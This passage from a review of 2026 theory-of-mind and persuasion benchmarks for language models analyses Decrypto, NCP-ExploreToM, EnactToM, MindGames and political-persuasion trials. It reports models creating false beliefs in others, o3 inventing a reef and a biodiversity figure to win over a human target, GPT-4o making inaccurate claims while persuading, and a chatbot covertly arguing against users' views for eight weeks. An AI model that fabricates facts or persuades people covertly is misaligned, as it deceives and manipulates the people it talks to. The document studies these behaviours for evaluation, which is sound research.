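The researchers also used the game to test false belief, by adapting a task in which children find pencils in a sweet box. They asked Eve to guess the keywords, then revealed them and asked what a second eavesdropper would have guessed. Most models did well when any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct, but none scored above 10 per cent when it had to repeat its own earlier guess exactly. That standard is harsh, because the researchers asked each question separately, without showing the model its earlier guess. The lay summary of *The Decrypto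 Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, published for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares the models' difficulties with those of children under five. This comparison is doubtful for false belief, because the version that most models passed is closer to what experimenters ask children.

The models did worse at taking Eve's perspective. After the model playing Alice had given its hints, the researchers asked it what Eve would guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and every other model in this test except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so on only about 52 per cent of turns. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and only a 1 in 24 chance of being right. Reminding them that Eve did not know the keywords did not help. Adults make a similar mistake in the director task when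 they reach for an object that only they can see.

Lupu and colleagues consider this a double failure, because if Alice expected Eve to guess the code, she should have given different hints. But the researchers asked for her prediction only after she had given the hints, so she may not have considered Eve's guess while choosing them. In a fairer test of whether Alice uses her predictions, the researchers would ask her to predict what Eve will guess from her hints, then let her change them.

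## Simulated worlds in which a model must use or create beliefs

A player in Decrypto can affect what others think only through her words. In a simulated building, a model can also control what others see, by moving an object or sending somebody out of the room. Researchers can check whether its plan worked and ask it about the same beliefs, which makes it easier to compare how well it reports beliefs with how well it uses or creates them. Studies from 2026 differ widely on which is harder.

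### Making Sally wrong about the marble and Anne wrong about Sally

The most systematic of these tests is NCP-ExploreToM, which Slater and colleagues published in June 2026. The model receives a list of statements about people, objects and beliefs, and has to make all of them true. One of their examples, with Sally, Anne and a marble in place of the placeholder names, has five statements:

- Anne is in the kitchen.
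- Sally believes that Anne is in the kitchen.
- The marble is in the kitchen.
- Sally believes that the marble is in the lounge.
- Anne believes that Sally believes that the marble is in the kitchen.

The characters believe only what they have seen. Somebody in a room sees everything that happens there, and somebody who enters a room sees what is in it, apart from the contents of containers. The model can also send people to a place where they see nothing. Leaving out the model's own movements, this plan works:

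1. Put Sally, Anne and the marble in the kitchen together.
2. Send Sally to the lounge.
3. Send Anne out of sight.
4. Take the marble to the lounge, where Sally sees it.
5. Send Sally out of sight.
6. Take the marble back to the kitchen.
7. Bring Anne back to the kitchen.

Sally now thinks that the marble is in the lounge, where she last saw it, and that Anne is in the kitchen, because she never saw Anne leave. Anne last saw Sally in the kitchen with the marble and doesn't know that it was taken to the lounge. These beliefs depend on the order of the steps. Sally sees Anne go if Anne leaves the kitchen first, and she sees the marble being removed if she is still in the lounge at step 6.

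In the matching question-and-answer version, a model passes only if it is right about all five statements, including the one about which room Anne thinks Sally believes the marble is in.

Slater and colleagues made 120 goals by combining up to three basic ones and set each goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Of the resulting 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Six models attempted every task, and 40 people attempted 15 each.

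| | Goals with only true beliefs | Goals with a false belief | Questions matching the false-belief goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | Not asked |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 achieved about 80 per cent of the goals overall and was the only model to beat the human group. Its lead came from the false-belief goals, since people did about as well on the others.

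The human scores are only a rough guide to what people can do. Participants had to pass two practice tasks to enter the study, which probably raised the average. But they had only one attempt at each of 15 unfamiliar puzzles, were paid about £7, and had little reason to try hard. They also dragged pictures around a screen, while the models worked in text, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-based pilot.

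All the models and the human group found false beliefs harder to create than true ones. Slater and colleagues find this mildly reassuring because it suggests that models may be worse at deceiving people than at informing them. However, the difference was small for GPT-5, the best model. Creating a true belief requires some thought about minds, but apparently very little, since Claude 3 Haiku achieved 88 per cent of the true-belief goals but only one of the 440 false-belief goals. In the version that people played, everyone and everything starts in the same room, so a player can often create true beliefs just by arranging the objects in front of everybody.

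The last-seen rule is always correct in this world, even for what Anne thinks Sally believes, which depends on where Anne last saw Sally with the marble. The characters have no desires and go wherever the model sends them. Success is therefore weak evidence that a model understands how beliefs and desires cause actions. It is better evidence of planning, because the model must arrange events so that the rule gives different results for different characters.

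### Achieving the goal but missing the question

Most of the stronger models found acting much harder than answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 209 of the 440 false-belief goals and answered all the questions correctly for 355. Its odds of success, which are successes divided by failures, were

acting: 209 / 231 = 0.9

answering: 355 / 85 = 4.2

so its odds when acting were about a fifth of its odds when answering. Slater and colleagues put the figure at about an eighth, using a statistical model that allows for the size of the goal and the setting.

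GPT-5 achieved 350 of the same goals and answered the questions correctly for 338 of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slater and colleagues also compared the two versions task by task.

| False-belief tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the goal and answered correctly | 183 | 276 |
| Only answered correctly | 172 | 62 |
| Only achieved the goal | 26 | 74 |
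| Failed both | 59 | 28 |

If answering were always easier than acting, the third row would be close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to this pattern than GPT-5 did. It achieved 31 per cent of the goals whose questions it got wrong and 52 per cent of the rest. GPT-5 achieved 73 and 82 per cent, so its wrong answers did little to predict which goals it would fail to achieve.

Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs. They suggest that companies increasingly train models to work as agents, which may help the models with tasks in which they act. Another possibility is that the two versions require different reasoning about the same beliefs. To answer the questions, a model has to follow whatever story the researchers' program generated, but when it acts, it can choose a simple plan and avoid events that are hard to keep track of.

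GPT-5 may also be worse at acting when there is more to plan. The experimenters later gave it another 240 false-belief tasks, each combining four or five basic goals. It achieved 58 per cent of the new goals and answered the questions correctly for 69 per cent of them. These figures come from subtracting the earlier results from the experimenters' combined totals.

The models tended to do worse at a wedding reception than in a government building, although the goals were the same and the setting should not matter to someone who reasons only about who saw what. People's scores varied less between settings than GPT-5's did, and Slater and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on a more general ability. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could give GPT-5's scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points between settings,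 and the actual figure was 4.7.

### A fact that only one agent knows

The model in NCP-ExploreToM has all the information and controls everyone. In *EnactToM*, published in May 2026, each agent in a simulated house has only part of the information the team needs. An agent may be barred from some rooms and can send only a few messages, often only to certain partners.

In one task, three agents had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. One agent knew which cabinet but was barred from the kitchen, and it worked on other jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone. Meanwhile, another agent, which knew where to find the frame, guessed the cabinet and asked a partner to put the frame there. By the time the first agent shared the correct cabinet number, the frame was on the wrong cabinet and the episode was nearly over. The first agent had apparently not considered what its partners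 would do without that information.

An agent could also fail such a task because it cannot find the frame or work the cabinet. The researchers therefore ran each candidate task with all private information shared among the agents, and rejected it if they still failed. This check is the benchmark's most useful feature, because without it 51 per cent of the generated tasks were unsolvable even for agents that had all the information.

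The check makes it more likely that missing information causes the failures, but it can't establish this for every task or model. The researchers kept tasks on which a target model succeeded with full information and failed with partial information. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task whatever its agents know. If it gets one run of each kind, the task will pass this filter with probability

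0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

even though the information makes no difference. A weaker model than the one used for the check might also fail with full information, and *EnactToM* lists separating physical skill from coordination in weaker models as future work.

### Where the score of zero comes from

*EnactToM* has 150 standard tasks and 150 hard ones. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, but they averaged 45.0 per cent on questions about what their partners knew. *EnactToM* concludes that models can report their partners' knowledge but cannot reliably use it.

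The two figures use different standards, because the 45.0 per cent is an average over single runs. The models completed 5.2 per cent of hard tasks in a single run. If every task were equally difficult and the runs were independent, the chance of three successes in a row would be

0.052³ ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,000, so a score of zero was almost inevitable. Requiring correct belief answers in all three runs lowers the average from 45.0 to 16.4 per cent. There is still a large gap on these tasks, but a fair comparison is 5.2 with 45.0 per cent, or 0 with 16.4.

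The results also seem to come from far fewer than 150 tasks per set. For a success rate p over n runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Gemini-Pro completed standard tasks in 39.2 per cent of runs, with a reported standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so

n = (0.392 × 0.608) / 0.045² ≈ 118

which is about 40 tasks with three runs each. Gemini-Pro also completed 62.5 per cent of the standard tasks at least once. That is 25 out of 40, but it is not a whole number out of 150. If a model completes none of 40 tasks reliably, the true proportion could still plausibly be as high as 7 per cent.

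The researchers also had an AI agent write new tasks after seeing examples, most of which GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed. Such failed tasks made up 90 per cent of the examples for the hard set and 80 per cent for the standard set. This is a good way to keep a benchmark difficult as models improve, but a low score on these tasks does not show how often models fail at household coordination in general.

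| Single-run averages | Standard: acting | Standard: reporting | Hard: acting | Hard: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| All seven models | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, average scores for acting and reporting were almost equal, and both Gemini models did better at acting. Three of the seven models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures, but the two averages are also close for the four models in the table. Reporting scores more than doubled from the standard tasks to the hard ones. There is no obvious reason why a harder household task would make a partner's knowledge easier to report, so the questions in the hard set were probably easier.

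The acting and reporting scores also cover different parts of the goal. In one example, a bowl must be on a table, a cabinet must be open, and one agent must know that another knows where the bowl is. Only the bowl and the cabinet count towards the acting score, and a question at the end tests the part about knowledge. A team can therefore complete the task without telling anyone it has done so, or fail it and still answer the question correctly.

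The researchers examined 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one of these, an agent opened a fridge, as the task required, but never told its partners. Its silence cannot by itself have caused the failure, because the fridge was open. Near the end of the run, the same agent was still looking for a bottle.

In other tasks, an agent had a private goal as well as the shared one. One agent had to leave a fridge closed although the team needed it open. It told its partners about the conflict in its first message, and *EnactToM* counts this as a failure to foresee that they could block its private goal. But companies train models to be honest and cooperative, so the agent may have foreseen this and told them anyway, which makes the result poor evidence about what the agent understood.

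### Gestures between small models

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can influence a partner through movement and expression as well as words. In its benchmark, MOSAIC, a character called Marie knows which of two boxes contains a reward. Over ten rounds, she either helps or misleads a partner through where she moves and looks, her facial expression and her answers to three questions. At the end, the box nearer to the partner opens.

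None of the eleven models that accept images did this reliably. Some could hardly move their characters, and others headed for the same side wherever the reward was. InternVL3.5 14B, playing Marie, moved and looked towards the reward fairly consistently when it was supposed to help, but its partner did not respond. The same model played both characters, so it could play Marie well and still fail by playing her partner badly. In one trial with Qwen3-VL 8B, Marie correctly told her partner that the treasure was in the light brown box, and the partner acknowledged this but then stepped towards the dark one.

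That trial is a clear case of a model failing to act on what it had just been told. But Yan and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. They also had no human players and did not score answers to questions about beliefs, so MOSAIC cannot measure how much worse the models were at acting than at reporting. The team's own system, which has a separate module for reasoning about others, produced the expected outcome in 70 to 92 per cent of trials, depending on the condition. This shows that the game is playable, but not that the other models failed because they lacked such a module.

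### Failures from teams doing other work

Researchers designed all these worlds to require reasoning about what others know. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) instead looks for such reasoning in records of AI agents that had failed at ordinary jobs, mostly writing software together. Other researchers had already labelled these failures as misalignment between agents, which covers cases where one agent does not properly account for another's role, knowledge or intentions.

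Ishfaq and Melo tried to turn each failure into a question about what a partner knew and what the agent should have done. In one case, an agent writing code had put a time in hours and minutes into a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The question was what the agent testing the code should check first. A good answer depends on noticing that the coding agent has misunderstood the format.

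Only 39 of the 242 failures they examined (16 per cent) produced a clear question of this kind. In many of the others, the agents repeated themselves or followed conflicting settings, or the record did not make clear what the partner knew. The 39 questions are too few for a reliable benchmark, and most came from one software-writing system. Still, the low yield is a reason for caution about *EnactToM*'s finding that nearly all the failures it examined came from poor coordination of knowledge. Agents can fail to work together for many reasons that have little to do with theory of mind, even when a researcher has labelled the failure a misunderstanding.

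*ToMAS* doesn't show whether models act on what they can report, because a model answers the questions in words and never rejoins the team. Ishfaq and Melo also used the questions to train a small model, but the training changed it so little that it gave the same answers to new questions as the untrained version.

### Why the studies disagree about the gap

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. In *EnactToM*, Gemini-Pro scored 12 percentage points higher on acting than on reporting in the standard tasks, but 57 points lower in the hard ones. Since the model was the same, the change must come from the tasks and the questions. A gap between the two scores therefore reflects the difficulty of the tests as well as the model's ability.

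NCP-ExploreToM gives the better comparison of reporting and acting, because its questions cover every statement that the model has to make true. It also builds its goals systematically instead of selecting those that models had failed. In its results, the gap was large for several models from 2025 and had closed for GPT-5, at least on goals of up to three parts. But the test leaves out much of what makes acting on beliefs hard in ordinary life. The model never has to find out what anyone knows, and nobody misunderstands it or refuses to cooperate.

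*EnactToM* includes more of these difficulties. An agent must work out what it knows that a partner doesn't, and decide whether to use a message to share it. Meanwhile, it must look for objects and wait for replies, and its partners can make mistakes. GPT-5.4's score of 3.3 per cent on the hard tasks is therefore compatible with GPT-5's 80 per cent on false-belief goals in a world where it controlled everything.

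An experimenter could find out which difficulty matters most by adding the difficulties to NCP-ExploreToM one at a time. The first change might hide some rooms from the model, so that it has to infer what Sally saw there. The next might let Sally ignore an instruction to leave. The experimenter could ask the same questions about beliefs at each stage. If the model still answered correctly but achieved fewer goals, its ability to report beliefs would no longer be enough to achieve them.

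## Persuasion experiments with people and language models

Unlike a model in NCP-ExploreToM, a persuader can use only words, and usually has to find out what the other person knows and wants. MindGames, the persuasion game about three policy proposals, tests whether people and language models can do this. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare people with OpenAI's o1-preview. In 2026 the same team tested a later OpenAI model, o3, and concluded that it could persuade people without planning theory of mind (planning from a causal understanding of their minds).

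### Why telling the target everything fails

Each of the three proposals increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader has eight messages to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

In the first experiments, the target is a program that the researchers call a rational bot. It scores each proposal *p* by adding up what it knows:

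V(p) = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is 1 if the proposal increases thing i, −1 if it decreases that thing and 0 if it has no effect. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the bot likes that thing, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. The sum covers only the facts the bot has. The bot chooses the proposal with the highest score, and if the top two tie, it keeps the one it preferred first.

In one of the game's five settings, a school is deciding whether to stop serving meat. In this invented example, the bot dislikes cost and likes student choice and animal welfare. The table shows how many points each fact is worth to the bot. Asterisks mark the four facts it does not know.

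| | Cost | Student choice | Animal welfare | Score at the start | Score after the right two facts | Score after all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | No effect: 0 | No effect: 0 | Increases: +1* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposal B | Decreases: +1* | Increases: +1* | No effect: 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Proposal C | Decreases: +1 | No effect: 0 | Decreases: −1* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bot starts out preferring C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. Telling the bot that A is good for animals only brings A level with C, and the bot keeps C, so the persuader must also say that C is bad for animals. But if she tells the bot all four missing facts, B wins with 2 points. Only one of the 16 possible selections from those facts puts A clearly ahead, and which one depends on the bot's values. If the bot did not care about animals, the two facts about A and C would change nothing.

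### The REVEALED and HIDDEN conditions

In the REVEALED condition, the persuader sees a list of the bot's information and values, and can win with a single message. In the HIDDEN condition, she has to ask for these details. The bot truthfully answers questions about its information, its values and its preferred proposal, but it doesn't disclose its values unless asked. It accepts whatever the persuader tells it and infers nothing from what she leaves out. Another language model, GPT-4o, identifies the facts and questions in each message so that the bot can respond.

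To win in REVEALED, a persuader has to work out which facts would change the bot's choice. In HIDDEN, she also has to notice what she doesn't know, ask about it, and avoid saying too much before she has the answers. The researchers therefore treat HIDDEN as the real test of planning theory of mind.

A persuader can also win by luck. Two of the nine facts help her, two harm her and five make no difference. If she states n facts at random, possibly repeating some, she avoids both harmful facts with probability (7/9)ⁿ. The rest of the formula is the chance that she has then stated both helpful ones:

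P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

This is highest when n is 6, at 7.5 per cent. The researchers rounded it up to 10 per cent for their tests with the bot.

Trial and error would do better than that. A persuader could state one fact at a time, ask each time which proposal the bot now prefers, and stop as soon as it names hers. She would win whenever both helpful facts came before both harmful ones, which is one time in six (about 17 per cent). She would not need to consider what the bot knows or values. A score a little above 10 per cent is therefore weak evidence of planning theory of mind, and the 2026 study says that its baseline does not rule out simple strategies.

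### People and o1-preview

In the 2025 study, 124 people played up to five games each and earned a dollar for each win. They won 29 per cent of 202 HIDDEN games, clearly more than they would have won by trial and error. They won only 22 per cent of 199 REVEALED games, even though these showed them the information they had to ask for in HIDDEN games. The difference was not significant. Some people won every game and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble taking in the instructions, which is plausible because players had to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information.

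The researchers had expected people to do better in REVEALED. In 2026 they treated a small gap between the conditions as a sign that a player relies on planning theory of mind. But a person who overlooked the extra list would also do equally well in both, so the gap is weaker evidence than the 29 per cent.

o1-preview won 78 per cent of its REVEALED games. Its HIDDEN score is unclear because the reported figures disagree. People did 11 points better, which puts o1-preview at 18 per cent. It gained 68 points between HIDDEN and REVEALED, which puts it at 10 per cent, and a comparison with other versions of the game gives 20 per cent. The statistical tests fit 18 per cent best. With about 200 games on each side, the gap between 29 and 18 per cent is about 2.6 times its standard error, close to the reported 2.75. A gap between 29 and 10 per cent would be nearly 5 times its standard error.

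o1-preview usually lost HIDDEN games by talking too soon. Its first message contained 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of its HIDDEN games, it said so much that the bot settled on the proposal that was best for the bot, and nothing could then change its choice. People asked about everything the bot knew and liked in about 40 per cent of games, whereas none of the five models in the study did so in more than 23 per cent.

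The researchers then tried easier versions of HIDDEN, with 20 games each. Adding a hint that the persuader might ask questions did not help o1-preview much. It won 60 per cent of games when it first saw an example of a perfect game, and 80 per cent, about the same as in REVEALED, when it had to choose from a menu of questions and statements instead of writing freely. It could evidently collect and use the information when asking was an explicit option. GPT-4o and two Llama models also asked more questions in the easier versions but won no more often, so failing to ask was not their only difficulty.

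In 2025 the researchers wrote that planning theory of mind "appears cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs". That claim is hard to reconcile with the menu result, and in their 2026 study they are more cautious about what causes the failure.

### o3 against the same bot

o3 won 6 per cent of HIDDEN games and 65 per cent of REVEALED games. The researchers compared it with the human games from 2025. People did significantly better in HIDDEN and o3 did significantly better in REVEALED. Its 6 per cent was not significantly below the 10 per cent baseline, so there is no good evidence that it did worse than chance.

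o3 did ask questions, about 4.7 per HIDDEN game compared with 6.1 for people. But it also stated 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and it sometimes asked too late. In one game, o3 opened by recommending a proposal because it would speed up the development of language models and increase public trust in them. Only in its fourth message did it ask how the bot felt about those two things, and the bot disliked both. o3 then insisted that a third effect was much larger than the others, although the game says nothing about the size of any effect.

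### People as targets

The researchers then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment, they assigned the targets values and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target | Persuader | HIDDEN games won | REVEALED games won | Questions per HIDDEN game | Facts stated per HIDDEN game |
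|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% of 202 | 22% of 199 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% of about 200 | 65% of about 200 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

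o3 did better than the human persuaders in all four comparisons with human targets, but its lead was significant only in the REVEALED games (p = 0.005 with assigned values and 0.013 with the targets' own). In the HIDDEN games, p was 0.10 and 0.58. The human persuaders did not do significantly better in REVEALED than in HIDDEN in either experiment. o3 did so only when the targets had their own values.

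The groups are small because the researchers excluded every game in which the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not fit the target's values. This removed half of the finished games in the second experiment and 61 per cent in the third. The rule is reasonable when the researchers assign the values, but when they estimate the values from a survey, a mismatch may mean the estimate was wrong.

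The 94 per cent is 17 wins in the 18 games left after exclusions, out of 83 finished games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 99 per cent. The exclusions also affect which differences are significant. If all the finished games in the third experiment are counted, o3 no longer does significantly better in REVEALED than in HIDDEN, but its lead over people in HIDDEN becomes significant. There is therefore fairly good evidence that o3 could persuade people at least as well as other people could, but it is less clear how much better it was, or how much it gained from being shown the target's knowledge and values.

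### How the persuaders succeeded

o3 asked human targets less than one question per HIDDEN game and still won about half of these games. To find out whether it had chosen the right facts, the researchers calculated what the rational bot would have done with the facts stated in each conversation. In the HIDDEN games with assigned values, o3 won 51 per cent but would have won only 2 per cent against the bot. For human persuaders, the figures were 34 and 2 per cent. Neither was winning mainly by telling the target the right two facts.

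The researchers conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. They argue that people have the ability but use it only when they must, as they did against the bot, and otherwise rely on easier methods such as familiar arguments. The results are good evidence that persuading a human target does not demonstrate planning theory of mind. They are weaker evidence that the successful persuaders ignored what the target thought or wanted, for three reasons.

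The bot is harder to persuade than a reasonable person. If two proposals are equally good, the bot keeps its earlier choice, whereas a person may agree to the one the persuader wants. In the second experiment, 20 per cent of targets chose a different proposal from the bot's that was just as good on the facts they had. Another 19 per cent chose one that was better for them than the bot's, and none chose a worse one. Some of these wins may have come from two people looking for a proposal that suited them both, which can involve a good deal of thought about what the other wants.

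GPT-4o also missed some facts. The researchers compared its labels for 74 messages with a human reader's and found that it had missed a stated fact in 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. The calculation therefore probably underestimates how often the bot would have changed its choice, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 51 and 2 per cent.

The calculation also excludes anything outside the nine facts. In a REVEALED game about ocean energy, a target told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most to her. o3 fitted its argument to this concern, replying that its proposal was right for her because reefs around the turbines would increase local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent. The game gives only the direction of each effect, so o3 had invented the reefs and the figure.

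The researchers' data give little support to their suggestion that o3 may have succeeded by flooding people with information. Once they accounted for the persuader and the game's condition, the number of facts stated did not predict success, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with fewer wins.

### Other reasons for failing against the bot

The 2026 study lists several explanations for o3's HIDDEN score besides a poor understanding of minds, including limits on planning, memory and keeping track of who knows what. o3 may also have struggled because the bot did not volunteer information. People tend to volunteer what matters to them, and a model trained on their conversations may have learned to expect this. Human persuaders did better with the same bot, so this cannot fully explain o3's score unless people also adapt more easily to such partners.

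Some models also ask too few questions in tasks that don't involve understanding another mind. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and other models on problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine with some necessary information missing. The models could request one item at a time and had to decide when they had enough. They often stopped too early. In logic problems with two missing items, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Yet they solved the logic problems correctly when the researchers supplied all the information. This closely resembles the difference between HIDDEN and REVEALED, although the logic problems don't involve anyone's beliefs or desires.

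With ordinary requests, too, models tend to answer without asking. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real requests that left out something important. The models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11 per cent of cases. Further training made one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, ask for the missing information in response to over 88 per cent of vague requests, without making it ask needless questions when a request was complete. These users often left out what they wanted, so the experiment doesn't separate a habit of not asking from poor theory of mind. But it suggests that training can change the behaviour that made o1-preview and o3 lose so many games.

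A model that makes its recommendation before asking what the listener wants will do badly with a reticent listener, whatever the reason. But the other explanations weaken the argument that o3 failed because it had only learned which cues go with which behaviour. To test that argument, an experimenter could pair each HIDDEN game with a puzzle that has the same structure but is about a machine's hidden settings. If a model failed only when the partner had beliefs and desires, that would be better evidence of a specific problem with reasoning about minds. The 2025 study tried something similar, replacing the other player with an automated screening system and avoiding words such as "think". o1-preview asked about everything more often in that version, but 20 games are too few to settle the question.

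o3 was also the only model in the 2026 study, and the version tested dates from April 2025. The result is no guide to how a model from late 2026 would do.

### Persuasiveness as a measure of social reasoning

Large trials also suggest that a model can persuade people without knowing much about them in advance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points. Personalisation, such as giving a model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, added only 0.4 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens before arguing, did worse than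 the basic instruction.

Personalisation should have helped more if persuasion depended mainly on a detailed model of the listener, although the models could also learn about people from their replies, whether or not they had information beforehand. Conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more for GPT-4.5. This might be because the models adapted to what people said, or because a conversation holds people's attention longer and has room for more facts. The trial is good evidence that models need little advance information to persuade someone, but it doesn't show how much they adapt during the conversation.

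Producing many facts also reduced accuracy. When instructed to focus on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A model can thus score higher on persuasion by making more claims, some of them false, without understanding the listener any better.

### Persuasiveness as a measure of risk

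o3 did very badly against the bot and still persuaded people, so a low score on MindGames is no reassurance that a model is unpersuasive. Evaluators who are worried about influence have to measure influence directly, and the result depends on what they measure.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro try to get people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. Focusing on information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Effects on attitudes and on signing were nearly uncorrelated, at 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the other. With so few conditions, a moderate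 correlation is still possible, since the plausible range for the first figure is about −0.5 to 0.5. Even so, an evaluator should not assume that the model that changes the most minds will also produce the most action. MindGames records only which proposal a target chooses, and the choice has no consequences.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it. For eight weeks, it argued against some users' views on a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. For a comparison group, a single openly persuasive conversation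 at the end of the study moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

The difference was partly due to lack of opportunity, because 40 per cent of the people who were supposed to receive the hidden persuasion never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Being in that group raised the share who heard at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect on anyone who did not hear them, the effect on those who heard one because of the experiment was about

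0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067

standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation compared with 212. Velez and colleagues had deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, so a company willing to be more obvious might have had a larger effect. It would also have been easier to catch, since users rated even this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

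A persuader's average effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them. Suppose one user in twenty would choose to have a conversation like the open one, and it would move them as much as it moved the people in the study. The average shift across all users would be 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018 standard deviations, about half the effect of the hidden persuasion. A trial with paid listeners can estimate the 0.36, but an evaluator has to observe ordinary use to find out whether one user in twenty or one in a thousand would choose the conversation.

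## What a pass or a failure can show

In the persuasion game MindGames, o3 usually lost to a bot that never volunteered its preferences, yet o3 persuaded people at least as well as other people did. Neither result alone shows how well o3 understood its listeners. A researcher can learn more by asking a player what someone else believes, giving the player a task that depends on that belief, and comparing the two results item by item.

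### Four outcomes on one item

In the helping test, Sally tugs at the lid of her locked basket, not knowing that Anne has moved her marble to the box. The player says where Sally thinks the marble is and, separately, chooses which container to unlock for her.

| | Unlocks the box (right) | Unlocks the basket (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Says "the basket" (right) | She may have acted on Sally's belief, but luck or habit could have led to the same choice | She knew the belief when asked, but did not use it or had some other difficulty with the task |
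| Says "the box" (wrong) | She succeeded in some other way, or misunderstood the question | She may have misjudged Sally's belief, or just lost track of the story |

One item can't show which of these explanations is right, but the pattern over many items can help. Suppose two players try 100 items each, and each player reports the belief correctly on 70 and acts correctly on 60.

| | Player A | Player B |
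|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 30 |
| Only the report right | 10 | 40 |
| Only the action right | 0 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |

Their averages show the same 10-point gap, but their correct reports and correct actions overlap differently. Player A never acts correctly without also reporting the belief correctly, as one would expect if her actions depended on understanding it. Player B acts correctly on 30 of the 70 items where she reports the belief correctly and on all 30 where she gets it wrong, so her actions apparently have some other source. With averages of 70 and 60, the report and the action could both be correct on anywhere from 30 to 60 items.

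Even a pattern like Player A's does not prove that a player uses what she reports, because some items are harder than others in both versions. Suppose half the items are easy, and a player gets 90 per cent of the questions and 90 per cent of the actions right on those. On the hard half she gets 30 per cent of each right. Even if her answer to an item has no bearing on her action, she will get both right on 45 items out of 100:

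(50 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (50 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 45

She then acts correctly on 75 per cent of the items she reports correctly and 37.5 per cent of the others, only because some items are harder than others. Running each item many times would show this, because the link between correct reports and correct actions would disappear within any single item.

The order of the two measurements also matters, because asking for a prediction can improve the action that follows. GPT-4 began taking turns with its partner only when the experimenters made it predict the partner's move first. With a model, a researcher can avoid this effect by starting a new conversation for each version of the test, but a child or an adult will remember the question.

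### Other causes of failure and success

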